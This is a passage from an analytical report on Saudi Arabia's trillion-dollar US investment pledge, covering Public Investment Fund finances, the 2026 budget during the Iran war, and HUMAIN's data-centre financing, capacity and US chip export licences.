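| About $335 billion | All Saudi investors | US bonds and listed shares held in July 2025 |

The $19.4 billion comes from a quarterly filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which large investors list their American shares. The filing leaves out private companies, property and most investment funds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Sovereign Fund Expands Its US Footprint With Investments Exceeding $170 Billion* describes the $170 billion as a running total. Selling shares would not reduce it, so it presumably includes shares that the fund has since sold, as well as the $58 billion of procurement.

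The PIF's American holdings are therefore larger than the filing shows, but much smaller than $170 billion. The filing is also an imperfect guide to the fund's future investment in the United States. Once the Electronic Arts takeover was complete, for example, the company's shares would stop trading and drop out of the filing, even though the PIF would own far more of the company. Still, if the PIF had been preparing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in America, it probably would not have spent the previous quarter selling out of American companies.

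### Borrowing, selling assets and buying American

Saudi Arabia's low debt was one reason to think it could afford the pledge. In May 2025 it had an A+ credit rating from S&P, the same as China and Japan. The IMF called its financial buffers "ample" and put its net foreign assets, meaning what Saudis own abroad minus what they owe to foreigners, at 59 per cent of GDP.

Global Finance's *Saudi Arabia* quotes an assessment by the Foreign Affairs Forum, a Dubai organisation, that most analysts believe the kingdom "has sufficient resources to back the pledge" using PIF assets, international partners and debt. The quoted passage does not name these analysts, and most of the economists who spoke publicly said something different. The forum also warned of harm to domestic priorities and a risk to public finances if oil revenue fell.

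Borrowing could in theory cover the whole pledge on a ten-year schedule. The IMF projected in 2025 that government debt would reach 40.6 per cent of GDP by 2030 without the pledge. Borrowing another $100 billion a year from 2026 would bring it to about 72 per cent, before interest. Many rich countries owe more than that. Finding lenders would be harder. In 2024 the Saudi government and the PIF together raised $26.8 billion in international debt, which helped make the kingdom the largest issuer of dollar debt among emerging markets outside China. To fund the pledge, the kingdom would need to raise almost four times that amount every year, on top of its existing borrowing. Andrew Farrand of Horizon Engage, a political risk consultancy, told Middle East Eye that the Saudis could keep borrowing for a long time before lenders stopped lending, but not indefinitely.

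Selling assets has limits too. The central bank needs large reserves to defend the riyal's fixed exchange rate with the dollar. At the end of 2024 it held $415 billion, or 187 per cent of the IMF's measure of adequacy (the recommended range is 100 to 150 per cent). Spending about $80 billion would have brought reserves down to the top of that range, and spending about $190 billion would have brought them to the bottom. At home, the PIF was slowing work on several planned share sales because of a weak market, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Wealth Fund Said to Slow Pace of Work* (2025).

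Selling foreign assets to pay for American ones is also a problem because many of the assets Saudi Arabia could sell are already American. If it sold US government bonds to build a factory in Ohio, its total investment in the United States would not increase.

With partners and loans, the PIF can make deals worth much more than the cash it puts in. In the $55 billion takeover of Electronic Arts, for example, $20 billion of the price was a loan, and the PIF already owned about 10 per cent of the company. That left less than $30 billion of new capital, to be provided by the fund and two American investment firms.

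The crown prince defended the pledge by saying that the opportunities were real, and told Trump that they "are just increasing more and more", according to the Senate Democrats' transcript. This reasonably answers the objection about borrowing, because an investment that earns more than the interest on the loan is worth making even for a country in deficit. But it doesn't explain where $1 trillion of such investments would come from. Michael Ratney, in CSIS's *Saudi Arabia’s Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump*, calls the pledge a "trillion-dollar soundbite" and adds that creating investment opportunities need not mean investing in the American economy.

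In May, Rachel Ziemba of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the most plausible way to reach the total. She expected the two governments to stay vague, combine purchases with proposed investments, and perhaps stretch any pledge over a decade or more. Counting purchases helps a lot because Saudi Arabia already spends heavily on imports. If it buys a turbine from General Electric that it would otherwise have bought from Siemens, the purchase adds to the pledge total without changing the current account.

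But the kingdom would have to switch a large share of its imports to American suppliers. The IMF's projections imply total imports of about $334 billion in 2025. If imports stayed at that level, Saudi Arabia could meet the pledge through purchases alone only by buying three-quarters of its imports from the United States for four years, or 30 per cent for ten. The American share in 2024 was 8.4 per cent, according to Callen, and China's was nearly a quarter. A mixture of purchases and investment over 15 or 20 years looks achievable, although the two countries would have done much of that business anyway.

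Martin (2025), in *MBS brings home a ‘Saudi First’ agenda from US visit*, wrote that in the November deals the Saudis concentrated on goods and services they could use at home. Aramco, the state oil company, signed agreements that included stakes in two American gas projects, but large commitments to buy American assets were mostly missing. Martin thought Saudi investments in the United States would probably not add up to $1 trillion. Counting the purchases would bring the total closer, but they were not the investment in America that the White House had described.

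## What was financed, built and licensed in 2026

### The Iran war and the Saudi budget

War broke out with Iran in late February 2026, three months after the pledge. Shipping stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, and attacks damaged Saudi petrochemical plants. Oil prices rose, but the kingdom could not ship enough oil to benefit fully. The law firm Steptoe wrote in April that the Saudi finance ministry expected more lean years despite the higher prices.

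By the third quarter, Saudi oil activity had shrunk by 14.6 per cent, according to the journalist 刘 (2026) in *沙特2027年预算出炉*. The government expected the whole economy to contract by 2.1 per cent over the year, after growing by 4.6 per cent in 2025.

Despite those figures, the government expected a smaller deficit in 2026 than in 2025, when it was about $71 billion. It forecast 245 billion riyals, about $65 billion or 4.9 per cent of GDP, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Higher prices probably made up for much of the lost oil. For 2027 the government planned a deficit of about $51 billion, mainly by spending less. It also assumed that the economy would grow by about 10 per cent as oil recovered, which is optimistic for a country still under missile and drone attack from Yemen's Houthis in November.

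MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that the kingdom's financing costs will rise by 31 per cent in 2027. But public debt is projected to remain low, at 35.9 per cent of GDP by the end of that year, and the finance minister said there was no need to draw on reserves, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves* (2026). Saudi Arabia has therefore covered its spending during the war so far, but it has no surplus to invest abroad.

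### The Public Investment Fund's new strategy

The PIF's board approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 on 15 April. According to Steptoe, the fund is moving from rapid growth to "sustained value creation" and efficiency. Its governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, said the fund had started to reassess its priorities before the war. By April, construction had nearly stopped on The Line, the linear city planned for Neom. The fund had also sold its 70 per cent stake in the football club Al-Hilal and had reportedly stopped funding the LIV Golf tour.

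The new strategy covers foreign investment and AI only in general terms. In *PIF releases 2025 Annual Report*, a press release circulated by Surbey (2026), the fund says it will invest abroad in "high-conviction" opportunities, with AI among its themes. The release gives no target for the United States.

The fund's international investments grew by 12 per cent in 2025, an increase of about $19 billion worldwide, some of which may have come from rising asset prices. Even if the fund invested $19 billion in the United States every year, it would need more than 50 years to reach $1 trillion.

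Steptoe also reports that the PIF had invested only $85 billion in Europe and North America since 2016, not counting the Electronic Arts takeover. This is hard to reconcile with the Saudi investment ministry's figure of $110 billion invested in the United States alone since 2017. The two sources presumably use different definitions, but the ministry had more reason to choose a generous one.

### Saudi money in American companies

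The largest identifiable deal is still the $55 billion takeover of Electronic Arts. The PIF and its partners agreed to it in September 2025, two months before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it. In March 2026 investors readily bought $18 billion of debt issued for the takeover, and in April Steptoe reported that the deal was on track to close later in the year. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, arranged the deal. The PIF has also helped the American media company Paramount Skydance finance acquisitions that the Trump administration supported. Steptoe sees these deals as a way to support the kingdom's political relationship with Washington, and warns that Congress could scrutinize them.

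HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI, part of a $20 billion funding round that closed in January 2026, is a clearer case of new money since the pledge. *xAI Receives $3B Investment From Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN* (Bowden, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early February and HUMAIN's holding became SpaceX shares. In a press release carried by Zawya, HUMAIN said it had been a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI. It owns only roughly 0.24 per cent of the merged company, according to The AI Track's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain Invests $3B in Musk’s xAI Before SpaceX Merger*.

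The xAI deal is much closer than the Electronic Arts takeover to what the White House described in November 2025, because it gave an American company new capital it could spend on data centres and staff. But the deal's $3 billion is 0.3 per cent of the pledge.

HUMAIN may soon invest more through a planned $10 billion venture capital fund, which its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said could launch at a larger size by the end of 2026. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. HUMAIN had a similar understanding with Luma AI. HUMAIN is investing abroad partly to find customers for its Saudi data centres.

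### How HUMAIN is paying for its data centres

Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, quoted by Hancock, said the PIF has told the companies it owns to rely less on its money. HUMAIN has responded by looking for money elsewhere. It is preparing to list its shares, aiming for both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and was reportedly seeking $2.5 billion from investors for a data-centre fund. Davis pointed out that a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead.

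Most of the new money so far has come from other parts of the Saudi state. Aramco has taken 49 per cent of HUMAIN, leaving the PIF with 51 per cent, in a transaction that included 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) for future investments. In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These were the first loans under a January framework that could provide up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of data centres.

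One of two loans provides up to $293 million for GPUs that would use about 25 MW. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that power connections, rather than chips, will delay construction. A simpler explanation is that a grid connection has to come first and is cheaper to build once at full size. But power is a real constraint, as Saudi data centres may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030, according to Al-Kinani's *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (2026).

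HUMAIN's goal of 3 GW by 2030 would cost roughly $65 billion, at about $22 million per megawatt. The GPU loan works out at nearly $12 million per megawatt, or more if the loan covers only part of the GPUs' price. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the construction contract for a 100 MW site, presumably without the chips, at about $1 billion, or another $10 million per megawatt.

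The Aramco transaction, the two loans and the proposed $2.5 billion fund add up to about $5.8 billion, enough for roughly 270 MW. That is less than a tenth of the money needed, though partners and customers would probably pay for some of the rest, and HUMAIN can borrow more. The reported goal has also changed. In September, Hancock gave it as 1.9 GW by 2030.

### Running, financed and planned capacity

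The table separates what HUMAIN was running in the second half of 2026 from what it had financed, started or only planned. Its sources are AMD (2026), Ismail's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026), EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), and the reports on the loans, the Riyadh site and xAI.

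| Project in Saudi Arabia | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN's cloud service on Nvidia chips | 1.1 MW | Running by September 2026 |
| First AMD and Cisco systems | Not given | Running by the end of August 2026 |
| GPUs under the November loan | About 25 MW | Loan signed |
| Nvidia expansion, first phase | 14 MW | Planned to start in late 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion, second phase | 70 MW | Planned for mid-2027, subject to final agreements |
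| Neom campus with DataVolt, first stage | 100 MW | Under construction, due in late 2027 or 2028 |
| Riyadh data centre | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October 2026 |
| Next AMD and Cisco stage | Up to 250 MW | Planned to come online from the second half of 2027 |
| xAI data centre | 500 MW | Planned, no date |

These figures should not be added together because they may overlap. The Neom and Riyadh projects are buildings, and chips listed in other rows may be installed in them. The November loan may also pay for the first phase of the Nvidia expansion.

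The AMD systems are probably the largest that HUMAIN is running. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called the site the company's biggest cluster outside the United States for inference, which means running trained AI models. Amin said that HUMAIN would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs in 2026, according to Middle East AI News. Each can draw up to 1.4 kilowatts (kW), so together they would need up to about 18 MW. Processors, networking and cooling would add to that, but the total would still be well below the 100 MW the partners had announced for their first stage.

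HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud is much smaller, at 1.1 MW, or perhaps 500 GPUs. Its customers include the Saudi commerce ministry, which uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Ismail reports that more than 90 per cent of the capacity is in use, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that HUMAIN can fill hundreds of megawatts.

In October 2026 HUMAIN announced that it would add up to 84 MW of Nvidia capacity, with about 27,000 GPUs. The first phase would use 14 MW for about 6,000 Blackwell chips, and the second would use 70 MW for about 21,000 chips from the next generation, Vera Rubin. Of the 70 MW, 20 MW is for HUMAIN's own cloud and 50 MW is for an American customer, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. HUMAIN's cloud is due to reach 35.1 MW by 2027. That equals its current capacity plus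 the 14 MW and the 20 MW, so the planned growth almost certainly consists of these chips.

The plan's figures also give a rough estimate of the power needed for the 600,000 Nvidia chips announced in November 2025. The plan has 84 MW for 27,000 GPUs, or about 3.1 kW each, and at that rate 600,000 would need almost 1.9 GW. Power per GPU varies with the chip generation, from 2.3 kW in the first phase to 3.3 kW in the second, which gives a range of 1.4 to 2 GW. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia, including those not used for AI, had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026. HUMAIN meant to put some of the 600,000 chips in the United States, but even half of them would need about twice that capacity.

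The 27,000 GPUs equal 4.5 per cent of the 600,000, and HUMAIN has not made clear whether they count towards that total. It announced them almost a year into a three-year plan.

At Oxagon, Neom's industrial port on the Red Sea, HUMAIN and DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a campus that could grow to 1.5 GW. Al-Rumayyan has called Oxagon a "must have", so the project looks safer than most of Neom. In May 2025, the White House listed DataVolt, a Saudi developer, for $20 billion of investment in American data centres.

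Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement in October to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon. The site is expected to start operating in phases from the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026), whereas MEED expects the first 100 MW in 2028. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports that Nebius would take half of that first stage. If Nebius signs a final contract, HUMAIN will have a foreign customer for a large part of the site before it opens, which should make it easier for HUMAIN to borrow.

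The xAI data centre was the most prominent project of the November 2025 forum, but it has made the least visible progress. In February 2026 xAI and HUMAIN still described it as planned, and it is not clear that construction has begun. SpaceX now owns xAI, which has left HUMAIN with a 0.24 per cent stake in SpaceX. The stake gives both sides a reason to continue the project, but it is too small to give HUMAIN much influence over when SpaceX builds.

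Amazon's Saudi cloud project was also due to launch in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026). The project is probably the general cloud service that Amazon had planned before the pledge, rather than the 100 MW AI site it announced with HUMAIN.

### Export licences after the first 35,000 chips

It is unclear how many of the chips that the US government authorised in November 2025 have reached Saudi Arabia. Judging by the systems that are running, HUMAIN appears to have used well under half of its allowance of 35,000 GB300s by September 2026. This assumes that AMD's chips count towards the allowance and that each is equivalent to about one GB300.

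HUMAIN's plans for the first half of 2027 may also fit within the allowance. The 13,000 AMD chips and 6,000 Blackwell chips total 19,000. The 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would use up the allowance faster, because it limits computing power and newer chips are more powerful. But about 15,000 of those 21,000 are for the American customer, which might get its own licence, as American companies in the UAE did in 2025.

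The next AMD stage will almost certainly need new permission. At about 3 kW per GPU, 250 MW would power some 80,000 GPUs, more than the limit allows even if the Commerce Department was counting modules with two GPUs each. AMD again listed export regulations and licensing among the risks to the project.

In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into export-control category A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. As a result, according to Hancock, G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, or for longer if it changes its structure. Saudi Arabia did not have the same status in September.

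G42 had held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman, who had called in January for clearer rules on the exports, told Hancock that HUMAIN was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. This is plausible, but the large stake HUMAIN has sold went to Aramco, and adding a second Saudi state owner does nothing to reassure Washington about who controls the chips.

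Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 added to the uncertainty. He had promoted sales to Gulf governments in person and knew their leaders. Soliman expects the existing deals to survive because they rest on agreements between governments, but thinks they will slow down. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Nvidia to honour its contracts, pay more attention to how buyers use its chips and announce fewer new deals. Both spoke to Hancock (2026) for *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*.

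Hancock reports that Gulf governments' more immediate worry is that Washington will approve exports more slowly. Senior members of Congress from both parties used the upheaval at Nvidia to push for tighter chip controls. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defence policy bill. The Chip Security Act matters most for HUMAIN, because its sponsors want exported chips to be able to verify their location. This would help prevent smuggling but not remote access. For now, the Commerce Department will decide on HUMAIN's next licence.
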